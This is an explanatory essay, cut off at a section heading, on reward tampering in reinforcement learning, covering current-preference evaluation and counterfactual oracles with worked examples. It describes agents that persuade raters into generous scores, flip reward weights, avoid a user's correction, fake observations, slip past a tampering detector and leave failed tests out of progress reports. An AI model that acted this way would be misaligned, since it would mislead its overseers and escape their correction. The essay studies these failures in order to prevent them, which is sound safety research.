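# Four designs for keeping an AI agent from tampering with the human judgment that rewards it

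## Why an agent may gain by changing the person who judges it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely next time. A programmer can write a rule that computes the reward in chess, but nobody can write one for a helpful reply or a sensible travel plan. Designers of assistants therefore rely on human judgment. Either a user rates the result, or a second program learns from many human judgments to predict the rating a person would give.

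When a person scores an agent's work, the agent can raise its score by doing the task better or by changing the person or what the person sees. The second approach is tampering with human judgment. It requires no malice and perhaps no understanding, since training will strengthen flattery if flattery happened to precede high ratings.

Between 2007 and 2022, researchers worked out four designs meant to keep an agent from gaining by changing the person who judges it. All four try to score the agent against a judgment that its own action did not shape. Evaluation by current preferences scores an action's predicted results by what the person wants now, not by what she may want later. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that earns reward only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. In decoupled approval, a person judges an action chosen independently of the one the agent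 carries out, and the agent learns from that judgment. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the reward along permitted causal routes.

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the reward arrives intact, so it cannot represent tampering. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a paper on a simulated test bed for tampering, trace this to the textbook's use of one number for two purposes. Reward defines how well the agent does the task, and it is also the signal from which the agent learns. The two are the same in a simulator, but they can differ when a person judges the agent, because the agent can affect that person. In their example, a personal assistant gets its user dependent on addictive games. The user's wants become easier to predict and satisfy, so the assistant's ratings go up.

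### Preferences, evidence and the record

An agent can interfere with a human rating at three points.

The first is the evaluator's preferences, the standards by which she judges. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that optimizes user satisfaction and ends up shifting its user "towards a disposition for assigning high ratings", or towards preferences that simple rules can describe. This kind of tampering is hard to catch because the user sincerely means the ratings she gives.

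An agent can also change the evaluator's beliefs, or the evidence behind them, without changing the evaluator's standards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. An assistant that leaves a failed test out of its progress summary misleads a human reader in much the same way.

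An agent can also corrupt the mechanism that records the score, without changing the person. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds. Two floor tiles hold the reward's weights for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a tile flips its weight between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes sets both weights to +1, then collects rocks as well as diamonds.

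The learning algorithm treats tampering with the feedback record, the user's beliefs and the user's standards as the same thing. Kumar and colleagues note that corrupting the function that computes the feedback is no different from corrupting each of its outputs, so long as the agent observes the same numbers. The reward doesn't favour one target over another, so training will tend towards whichever is easiest to reach. The differences matter a great deal to a designer, because a locked server protects the record and an independent source of evidence protects the user's beliefs, but neither does much for a user whose standards have changed.

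*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning rewards from people, distinguishes reward tampering from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function but leaves the process that computes the reward alone. This distinction is clear when the agent alters the recording mechanism but less clear when it manipulates evidence, because Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat fooling a reward function through its inputs as a kind of gaming. Tampering also has to be distinguished from ordinary influence. A good tutor changes what a student admires, and may well get better reviews for it. In the formal work, the designer states in advance the conditions under which the reward is supposed to track the intended task, and an action counts as tampering with the reward function if it breaks one of them. Someone therefore has to decide first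 which changes in a person are improper.

### An assistant whose user rates it

In an invented example, an assistant chooses one of three ways to handle a request, and its user then rates it. Each option has a quality, measured by the standards the user holds before the assistant acts, and each may shift the ratings she gives from then on. Her rating is the sum of the quality and the shift.

| Option | Quality by present standards | Shift in later ratings | Rating received |
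|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Persuade | 3 | +5 | 8 |
| Engaging | 7 | +0.5 | 7.5 |

In Plain, the agent does competent work and leaves the user's standards as they were. In Persuade, it does poor work and uses the effort it saves to talk her into judging generously. In Engaging, it does the best work of the three, and she becomes slightly easier to please as a side effect of enjoying it.

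An agent that maximizes ratings picks Persuade, which earns a rating of 8, against 7.5 and 6 for the other options. By the user's present standards, Persuade is the worst option, four points below Engaging. Its rating is only half a point higher than Engaging's, and with a shift of less than 4.5, Engaging would have had the higher rating. But the table counts only one rating. If the shift lasts, it also raises every later rating by 5, so an assistant that is used for a long time has more to gain from persuading early.

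### Two routes from action to rating

Researchers study such cases with causal influence diagrams. In these graphs, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its reward, and circles everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. No chain of arrows may loop back to its start.

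For the rated assistant, the graph has two routes:

action → outcome → rating

action → evaluator → rating

The "evaluator" node represents the user's standards and beliefs when she gives her rating. Designers want reward to come through the upper route, but Persuade earns most of its score through the lower one.

We need counterfactuals to define precisely what it means for an agent to gain through a variable. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different and every chance event had turned out the same. We compute one from a causal model by holding the chance events fixed, setting that one variable directly, and recalculating everything that depends on it.

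Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build their definition of a control incentive (in full, an "instrumental control incentive") on this. Take an agent whose policy is optimal for its reward U, and a variable X. Let X_d be the value X would have had if the agent had made some decision d. Now compute the reward with X replaced by X_d, while the agent's real decision keeps its effect along every other route. A control incentive over X exists, given what the agent observes, when for every optimal policy

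E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

In the example, the optimal decision is Persuade, and U is 8. Let X be the user's standards and d be Plain. The work still has a quality of 3, as under Persuade, but the user judges it by the standards she would have had under Plain, and the rating falls to 3. Since this differs from 8, the agent has a control incentive over her standards. If X is instead the quality of the work, the same substitution gives 6 + 5 = 11, which also differs from 8, so the agent has a control incentive over quality too, as it should. The incentive is a worry only when the agent should not influence the variable.

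Without Persuade on the list, Engaging has the highest score, 7.5. If the user's standards were those Plain would have left, Engaging would score 7, which is still higher than Plain's score. The extra half point therefore doesn't change the agent's choice, but there is still a control incentive under the definition because some of the reward came through the user's standards. The definition doesn't measure how strong the incentive is.

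The graphical test also does not detect every influence an agent has. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), whose formal account of intention has the same graphical test, gives the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would still have wanted the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the insurance money anyway. Similarly, if the user's 5-point shift were guaranteed whatever the assistant did, Plain would score 11 and Engaging 12, and the assistant would have no reason left to persuade, so the shift was a means to a higher score. Influence that is not a means can still do damage, so Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add a condition that the person be robust to unintended influence.

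### What the graph can settle

Computing a control incentive takes numbers that nobody has for a real user, but the graph alone can show whether such an incentive is possible. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward.

The first half of the proof assumes that no such path exists. Then either no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to the reward. In the first case, X has the same value under any decision, so replacing X by X_d changes nothing. In the second, changing X does not affect the reward. The two expectations are therefore equal in both cases, and there is no incentive. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct, for any graph that contains the path, at least one set of numbers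 under which the incentive appears.

Earlier versions of the test were looser. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) required, roughly, only a path from X to the reward. Consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The opinions a user held before seeing any post affect her clicks, so the 2019 test flags them, although no post can change them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) identified this as a shortcoming, because the test attributes to the agent incentives to do things it cannot feasibly do. The 2021 criterion excludes the user's earlier opinions but still flags her opinions after reading the posts, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks.

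If the path is missing from the graph, the theorem rules out the incentive, whatever the numbers are and however capable the agent becomes. If the path is present, the theorem shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and a particular system may have different numbers. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. For example, the assistant's user might have standards that no reply can change. A designer who is unsure of this would keep the arrow from action to evaluator, but all three shifts would be zero, the ratings would be 6, 3 and 7, and the agent would gain nothing by trying to change her standards. It would also have nothing to gain from changing an evaluator who already gives everything top marks.

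This asymmetry suits a designer, who wants to show that an incentive is absent. But if the diagram omits a causal link that exists in the real world, the proof does not apply to the real system. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known, but reply that many of them follow from design choices the designer already knows. They also concede that the graphs cannot compare the strength of incentives and are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

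### Why a guard on the rating is not enough

The simplest remedy is to keep the agent away from whatever produces its score, so that its actions can't influence the evaluator. This sometimes works. Kumar and colleagues give the examples of simulated environments, where the program isolates the reward from the game, and laboratory robots that work away from the computers that score them. Training only on data collected beforehand has a similar effect, but they expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would let the agent influence the evaluator again.

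Isolation fails when the agent's job is to deal with the judge. Kumar and colleagues observe that a robot that moves objects while a supervisor watches can avoid influencing her more easily than a system that has to talk with her. An assistant's service consists of its replies, and her view of it depends on them. More generally, in their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

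Another remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated room where an agent collects apples and its reward is read from the distance between two movable blocks. An ordinary agent learned to push the blocks and tampered in 78% of episodes. The researchers then trained a neural network to detect tampering. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that estimate passed 50%. The network detected every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that had never trained with it.

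An agent trained with the detector still tampered in 84% of episodes. It had learned to go back and forth between the blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. The penalty brought no visible improvement. The difference between 84% and 78% is not meaningful, because each agent had only two or three training runs and the ordinary agent's results varied by about 20 points between runs. This was one detector in one toy world, with blocks in place of a person, and the same researchers regard detection as a useful complement to other methods. But the result is consistent with the worry that, as long as tampering increases reward, an agent in training will keep searching for a kind the detector does not recognize.

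Under all four designs, the agent can still influence the person, but the designs change what counts as reward so that the agent no longer gains by doing so. Their methods and drawbacks differ, and we can compare them by asking four questions.

- Which influence does the design block? A method that protects the record of a rating may do nothing for the standards behind it.
- What information does it need? To score the assistant by a judgment it did not shape, somebody has to obtain that judgment, by asking at the right moment, by predicting it, or by working out what the user would have thought otherwise.
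- What does it cost in usefulness? Ratings also carry news, for instance that the user has changed her mind for good reasons, and a design that discards the influence may discard the news with it. Engaging is a test here, since it is the best work on offer and it does move the user a little.
- How does it fail? Each guarantee rests on assumptions about the person, the agent and the arrows between them, and when one of those is false Persuade may come out on top again.

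## Judging future outcomes by present preferences, 2007 to 2021

Evaluation by current preferences changes one index in the agent's objective, so that the present reward function scores future outcomes. If an action makes the evaluator more generous tomorrow, that generosity adds nothing to the action's score today. The papers' term for this is current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function.

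### From self-rewriting programs to reward functions

The idea comes from research on programs that can edit themselves. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal. He published the design again as a book chapter in 2007. Before each rewrite, the program must formally prove that making the change now gives higher utility, by its current utility function, than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. It can therefore adopt a new utility function only if doing so is provably better by the standards of the old one. For example, a program built to win at chess could not switch to the easier goal of losing, because losing scores badly under its current goal.

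Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that a reinforcement learner's only goal is to maximize reward, a goal that does not match what people want. He proposed agents that maximize a utility function, which they may not know at the start but can learn if the designer tells them what counts as evidence about it. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) examined agents that can edit themselves. According to a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), one of its results is that an agent may change its code so that it can no longer optimize its utility function, and in that sense it is mortal.

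In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent's ability to modify itself is dangerous. They worried that an agent could escape its designers' control by giving itself an easier goal. They concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

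An agent that meets both conditions protects its current goal, which is desirable only if that goal is right. In a paper on reward tampering, first circulated in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues considered a designer for whom this is a problem, because the designer expects to get the reward function wrong at first and correct it later. They kept the rule of scoring outcomes by current preferences and asked separately whether the agent should anticipate changes in those preferences.

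### One changed index

Let time run in steps up to a final step m. Write S_t for the state of the world at time t and Θ_t for the reward function in force at that time, so that the agent receives R(S_t; Θ_t). An ordinary reinforcement learner that decides at time k maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over t = k+1, …, m.

Evaluation by current preferences replaces this with

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

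Under the ordinary objective, the agent can raise its total reward by improving the states or by changing the later reward functions that score them. The only reward function in the revised objective is Θ_k, which existed before the agent chose its action, so the action cannot alter it.

But the agent decides again at time k+1, this time using Θ_{k+1}. If the reward function has changed in between, the agent now pursues something else and may undo its own work. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Such reversals are called time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues model the agent as a series of agents, one for each time step, each with its own objective and each starting from the state the previous one left.

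The definition does not specify how the agent should predict its own later actions. To score a plan at time k, the agent must predict states that depend on those actions. It could predict the actions realistically, as choices made under later reward functions, or as if it would make them all under Θ_k. The revised sum is the same in both cases, but the two predictions lead to very different behaviour.

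### Planning around the change, or ignoring it

Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering, with TI for time-inconsistency, if it predicts its later choices realistically. Such an agent can no longer gain by making a later reward function generous, but it can still gain through the actions which that function will produce. The causal route runs as follows:

action now → later reward function → later action → later state → score by present preferences

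The agent normally does best by using this route to keep the later reward function as it is, so that its later actions serve its present objective. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents in general would preserve their goals for this reason. In the formal result, the agent needs only to ensure that whatever is optimal under the later function is also optimal under the present one, so it may tolerate an edit that makes no difference to its behaviour.

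A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would control every later action and would never observe a later reward function. The designer deliberately makes the agent plan on this false assumption. Under it, the later reward function has no effect on later actions, which removes the second arrow in the causal route above. The agent therefore has no reason to protect or change its reward function. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same technique in 2016 to build agents that do not resist interruption.

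### Rocks and diamonds

The three kinds of agent behave differently in the gridworld of the previous section. At each step the reward is the rock weight times the number of rocks in the goal area, plus the diamond weight times the number of diamonds there. The weights are initially wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. One tile represents the user, and when the agent steps on it, the weights change to their intended values of −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if the agent walks around the user or steps on a tile that flips a weight.

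The reward per step follows from the weights:

| Weights | One rock in the goal | One diamond in the goal | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken start (rock +1, diamond −1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After the user's correction (rock −1, diamond +1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| After tampering (both +1) | +1 | +1 | +2 |

A standard agent reaches the bottom row by tampering. From these starting weights, it only has to flip the diamond weight and avoid the user.

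A TI-considering agent scores every possible future by the top row, because those weights are in force when it first decides. It gains nothing from changing the weights to the bottom row, since it would still count each diamond in the goal area as −1. But if it met the user, it would later follow the corrected weights and fill the goal area with diamonds. Its best plan is therefore to gather rocks and stay away from both the user and the weight tiles. The agent never touches the weights, but it tampers by avoiding the correction, and it does the wrong task indefinitely.

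A TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. It plans without considering how the user would affect its later choices, so it treats her tile like any other and crosses it on its way. The user then corrects the weights. At the next step the agent reads the corrected weights, makes a new plan and gathers diamonds, as the designer intended.

This success depends partly on the layout, which puts the user in the agent's way. If she stood in a far corner, the objective would give the agent no reason to go to her, and it would keep collecting rocks. The objective also would not keep the agent off a weight tile on its shortest route, so an agent with no incentive to change its reward function may still change it by accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend the TI-ignoring agent only in some cases, depending on whether the designer cares more about protecting the reward function from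 accidents or about leaving the user free to change it.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results hold only if some arrows are missing from the causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues state the missing arrows as three assumptions.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can see it or respond to it, the agent may gain by changing it, even when the agent scores the results by its present preferences. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an agent with a partly visible utility function might alter it to become a better partner in cooperation, to make its promises and threats believable, or to resist blackmail. A negotiator does something similar when she commits in advance to walking away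 from a low offer.

The reward function must also be uninformative about the world, meaning that once the agent knows the present state and its own action, learning the reward function doesn't improve its prediction of the next state. Otherwise the agent may have a reason to disturb the reward function as an experiment, because it could learn something useful from the user's reaction.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world at each time and gives no weight to what the reward function will be at that time. A user who hopes to acquire a taste for opera, for example, has a preference about her later preferences. If the reward function included that hope, the agent would gain by changing her taste, and its objective would again depend on the later reward function.

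A TI-considering agent needs all three assumptions. Everitt and colleagues show that under these assumptions, its only possible incentive regarding the reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent needs only privacy and the state-based form to have no incentive to influence the reward function. It does not need the assumption about information because it plans as if it will never observe later reward functions, so it cannot plan to learn from them.

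The authors concede that many settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions and offer them as a checklist for judging particular systems. Privacy is the hardest assumption to satisfy when the reward function is a person's own judgment. A program on a locked server can be private, but anything that changes a person's preferences also changes what she buys, writes and asks for.

### From a reward function to a frozen preference model

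A standard agent has to predict only the rewards it will receive. A TI-ignoring agent has to know more, as its procedure makes clear:

1. For each candidate policy, predict the states that would follow.
2. Apply the present reward function to every predicted state.
3. Add up the scores.
4. Carry out the first action of the best policy, then repeat the procedure with whatever reward function holds at the next step.

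The agent therefore needs a model that predicts states of the world and a reward function that it can apply to hypothetical situations, most of which will never happen. A TI-considering agent must also predict its later reward functions. It plans backwards from the final step, because the best action now depends on which actions it would choose under each later reward function.

Many learning algorithms don't build such a model of the world. Based on earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some of these algorithms may still treat changes of objective in one of the two ways. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the best available action would always follow, which resembles the TI-ignoring assumption. SARSA estimates it from the action the agent actually takes next, and some variants may behave like TI-considering agents. The earlier analyses cover only how an algorithm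 responds when something alters its later behaviour. To score outcomes by current preferences, the designer still needs a reward function that the agent can consult.

A program can answer as many queries as the agent sends, but no person can review thousands of imagined futures before every reply. If she tried, she would be talking with the agent the whole time. The designer therefore needs a frozen preference model to stand in for her, which is trained on judgments she has already made and then held fixed.

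In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply this remedy to the system that recommends posts. They reward it for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, rather than for her actual clicks. The posts can still change her opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The design is also a simple case of a path-specific objective.

Whether freezing the model is enough depends on what the model scores. In the redesigned recommender, it scores the posts themselves, so the user's later opinions can't affect the scores. But suppose an assistant's frozen model scores events in the user's life, and correctly records that she likes to file her tax return early. If the assistant makes her anxious about deadlines, her preferences change, she files early, and the assistant scores well. Freezing the model prevents the change in her preferences from altering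 how outcomes are rated, but the change still affects the outcome through her behaviour, so the privacy assumption fails.

### What the agent does not prepare for

A TI-ignoring agent accepts correction, but it does not prepare for one, even when the correction is certain. Suppose ten steps remain in the gridworld, the weights are still wrong, and the user is certain to correct them after the second step. The agent can push a rock into the goal area immediately. Under its present weights, the rock earns +1 at each of the ten steps, for a total of 10. Under the weights in force at each step, it earns +1 twice and −1 eight times, for a total of −6. The loss is small if the agent can push the rock out again after the correction. But the agent can only push objects, so it cannot remove a rock from a corner.

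People who work for others routinely avoid this kind of loss. A builder who expects the client to change her mind about a wall will leave that wall until last. An agent can do the same if it treats the right reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it, along the lines of Dewey's proposal. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In the gridworld, such an agent goes straight to the user before pushing anything, if it knows it can trust her update. While it remains uncertain, it can plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. Counterfactual reward, the function the agent would have learned under a fixed safe policy, has the same advantage.

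Direct learning requires the designer to specify how the user's data relate to what she wants, and the agent cannot check this specification from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A TI-ignoring agent cannot make that mistake, because it adopts whatever reward function it finds at the next step. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two designs, so that the agent learns directly but ignores the prospect of changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace that process with one that outputs the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to stop her.

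Scoring future outcomes by current preferences removes one reason to tamper with the reward function, but it does not correct errors in that function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies the need to write the utility function by hand as the main drawback of the related "utility agents" that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. Training a model on human judgments avoids that need but keeps any mistakes the model has learned. An agent that searches many possible futures for the highest score is also likely to find the ones that the model overrates.

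How long an error lasts depends on how often the designer renews the model. Under the original scheme, the agent reads the reward function at each step, so a correction takes effect immediately. A model frozen for a year keeps its errors for a year and misses any change in the user's preferences, including one the agent did not cause. Frequent renewal brings back some of the original exposure to tampering, because if the agent has meanwhile altered the user's standards, by accident or otherwise, the new model will learn the altered ones. The TI-ignoring scheme gives the agent no incentive to alter those standards, but it does nothing to reverse the change if it happens.

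### Fixed preferences, false evidence

The revised objective scores states of the world, S_t. Outside a simulator, a reward function receives only evidence of those states, such as a camera image, a transcript or a progress report. An agent can falsify this evidence without changing the preferences, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering.

Ring and Orseau analysed the problem in 2011 using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to turn any observation into any other. At first it passes everything through unchanged. They then ask which kinds of agent would use it. A reinforcement learner would, because its reward is part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward forever.

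Their goal-seeking agent is a more telling case for frozen preferences. Its goal never changes, but that goal is a condition on the agent's observations. The agent earns 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that the box can produce the required observations in two steps and that honest work would take five. If the agent assigns probability P to the box working, then trying the box is worth at least P × 1/4, and honest work is worth at most 1/32. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/8, and if the box works, the agent will have satisfied its original goal.

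Schmidhuber's proof requirement offers no protection here, because the standard utility function in *Gödel Machines* adds up reward inputs whether they are true or false. Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would not prevent the reinforcement learner from using the box. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat a single action that stimulates a pleasure centre, and in which the machine might delete most of its own software to do so faster.

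Everitt and colleagues built the problem into a second version of their gridworld. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and the fake stays in view as the agent moves. The reward function correctly rewards diamonds throughout, but the agent gets the highest observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

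When the agent and the reward function rely on the same observations, the agent has a reason to avoid this behaviour, because covering its lens would also stop it from seeing where it is going. It loses that reason when the two have separate sources of information, as an assistant and the person judging it usually do. An assistant that gives its user a false account of its work still has accurate information itself, so it can go on working, or avoiding work, as competently as before.

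### Rewarding what the agent believes

One reply is to make the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. In the second gridworld, that history includes the agent's visits to the tile that makes fake diamonds, so the reward function can withhold reward for them. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function without the tampering problem exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent for following that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. But a designer who could write down the policy would not need to train an agent. A useful reward function would have to recognize success by routes the designer had not foreseen, and the existence proof does not show how to construct one.

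Belief-based rewards, which Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard's 2012 proposal, depend on the agent's belief state instead of its raw observations. The belief state is an internal summary of the agent's history that the agent already keeps for planning, because it lets the agent predict what it will observe next. It might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal activity of a neural network. Observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate.

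In the gridworld, this removes the gain from covering the lens. Trying to add a fifth fake picture clears them all, so an agent that has learned to predict its observations must predict what it would see after clearing the lens, which requires keeping track of the real diamonds. Its belief state contains their positions even while its view shows four fakes. A reward function that uses those positions gives reward only for real diamonds.

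The agent might instead try to change the predictive model that produces its beliefs, which again raises the issue of time-inconsistency. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist changes to its predictive model, even improvements. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

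The method also depends on two further conditions. First, the observations must eventually reveal whether the task has succeeded, because a model trained only to predict observations need not represent a fact that never affects them. If a fake diamond could never come off the lens, the model might represent it the same way as a real one. Second, the reward function must interpret the belief state correctly. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent can score well by entering them, so the problem of fooling the judge remains, but inside the agent.

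Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with no incentive to tamper with its predictive model will keep a stable relation between its beliefs and the world, so its beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle". They combine belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring evaluation by current preferences and conclude that, under their assumptions, this agent has no incentive to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. They reasoned about optimal agents and left for later work both building such agents and finding out whether training can make beliefs transparent. An assistant's reward function would have to distinguish the assistant's belief that the work is done from its belief that the user thinks it is done.

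## Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads, 2017 to 2021

An agent that scores outcomes by fixed preferences can still gain by deceiving whoever reports the outcomes. The counterfactual oracle, a system that can only answer questions, removes that gain by earning reward only for answers that nobody reads.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed this method for a more alarming case than flattery. They assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence that gets the highest possible reward for escaping from the computer that confines it. They also assume that at least one answer would lead to the oracle's release if people read it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer to any question. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones, such as when an oracle tries to talk a user into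 a higher rating.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking a few of the oracle's answers automatically and hiding those few from everyone, so that the oracle gains by being right but not by manipulating people. Ending the episode by switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would also remove the incentive to manipulate people, but it would leave the oracle no incentive to be right.

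### One question from start to finish

Suppose an investor wants to know what a company's shares will cost in three months. With a counterfactual oracle, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The investor specifies the quantity F so exactly that a program can look it up later, for instance as the closing price that a named exchange publishes on a given day.
2. The oracle outputs its answer, a number o.
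3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E, and give it a small probability, such as 1%.
4. If no erasure occurs, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does the investor see the answer.
5. If an erasure occurs, the investor never sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, looks up F and gives the oracle a score S(F, o).

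The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle can't earn a reward by manipulating a reader, because every answer read in step 4 earns zero and nobody reads the answers in step 5. The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. If it could tell that someone would read a particular answer, it would know that the answer would earn zero whatever it wrote, and the reward would give it no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one.

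### Why an honest forecast scores best

The score has to make honesty the best policy in the erased episodes. A proper scoring rule does this: its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of F. One example is the squared error with a minus sign. If F has expected value μ and variance σ², then

E[−(F − o)²] = −σ² − (μ − o)².

The oracle cannot change the first term, and the second is highest, at zero, when o = μ. If the share price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, the expected score is −100 for an answer of 50 and −200 for an answer of 60.

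Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for a whole family of such rules. Take any strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)·g′(o).

The expected score is g(o) + (μ − o)·g′(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent to the graph of g at o. The tangent lies below the graph everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = μ. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term F² that the oracle cannot affect in an erased episode.

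Adding the erasure event changes the quantity that the oracle forecasts. Its expected reward is

E[I_E · S(F, o)] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E].

The probability P(E) scales the reward without changing which answer is best. After an erasure nobody has read o, so F does not depend on it, and the scoring rule applies as before, but to F's expected value in erased episodes. The best answer is

o = E(F | E),

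the value to expect if nobody ever reads the forecast.

The same method works for other questions. The investor can ask for several numbers at once and add up their scores. He can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. The rule then scores that probability against 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest report of a probability p has an expected score of g(p), so if g is also increasing, the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome.

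### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with forecasts that change what they forecast. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to predictions. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of x = 26 − i, so profits run from 0 to 25. If people read a forecast o, the profit becomes

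0.7x + 0.6o.

The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on the answers that people read.

| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Oracle's answer | Profit once people read it | Self-fulfilling answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

A self-fulfilling answer comes true because people read it. Here it must satisfy o = 0.7x + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75x, or 10.5 for the company that would otherwise make 6. A perfectly trained oracle answers x instead, and the profit is then 1.3x. Its squared error is 0.09x², which averages about 19.1 over the 26 companies. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't report the 10.5 or the 19.1, which are calculated here from the experiment's formula.

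More training would not reduce this error, because the oracle is correctly forecasting what will happen if nobody hears the forecast, and in 99 cases out of 100 somebody does. Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader needs. The forecast suits someone deciding whether to build a flood wall, who wants to know what the river will do if nobody acts, but an investor who wants to know the actual profit gets a figure that is too low by nearly a quarter.

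Forecasts that people read are harder to interpret. Stuart Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) points out that an ordinary predictor whose forecasts affect the world tends towards a self-fulfilling forecast, and that people who don't understand the world very well have no idea what that forecast might be. Armstrong suggests computing the forecast both with and without the assumption that it is erased before anyone reads it. The gap between the two shows how much a forecast could manipulate its subject. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, the gap is 4.5.

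The network in the experiment could not have manipulated anyone, so the result is evidence about what the oracle's answers mean, not about whether a smarter oracle would be safe. It also shows that an oracle with no incentive to influence people still influences them, since the honest forecast of 6 added 1.8 to the company's profit.

### Questions that resolve without the answer

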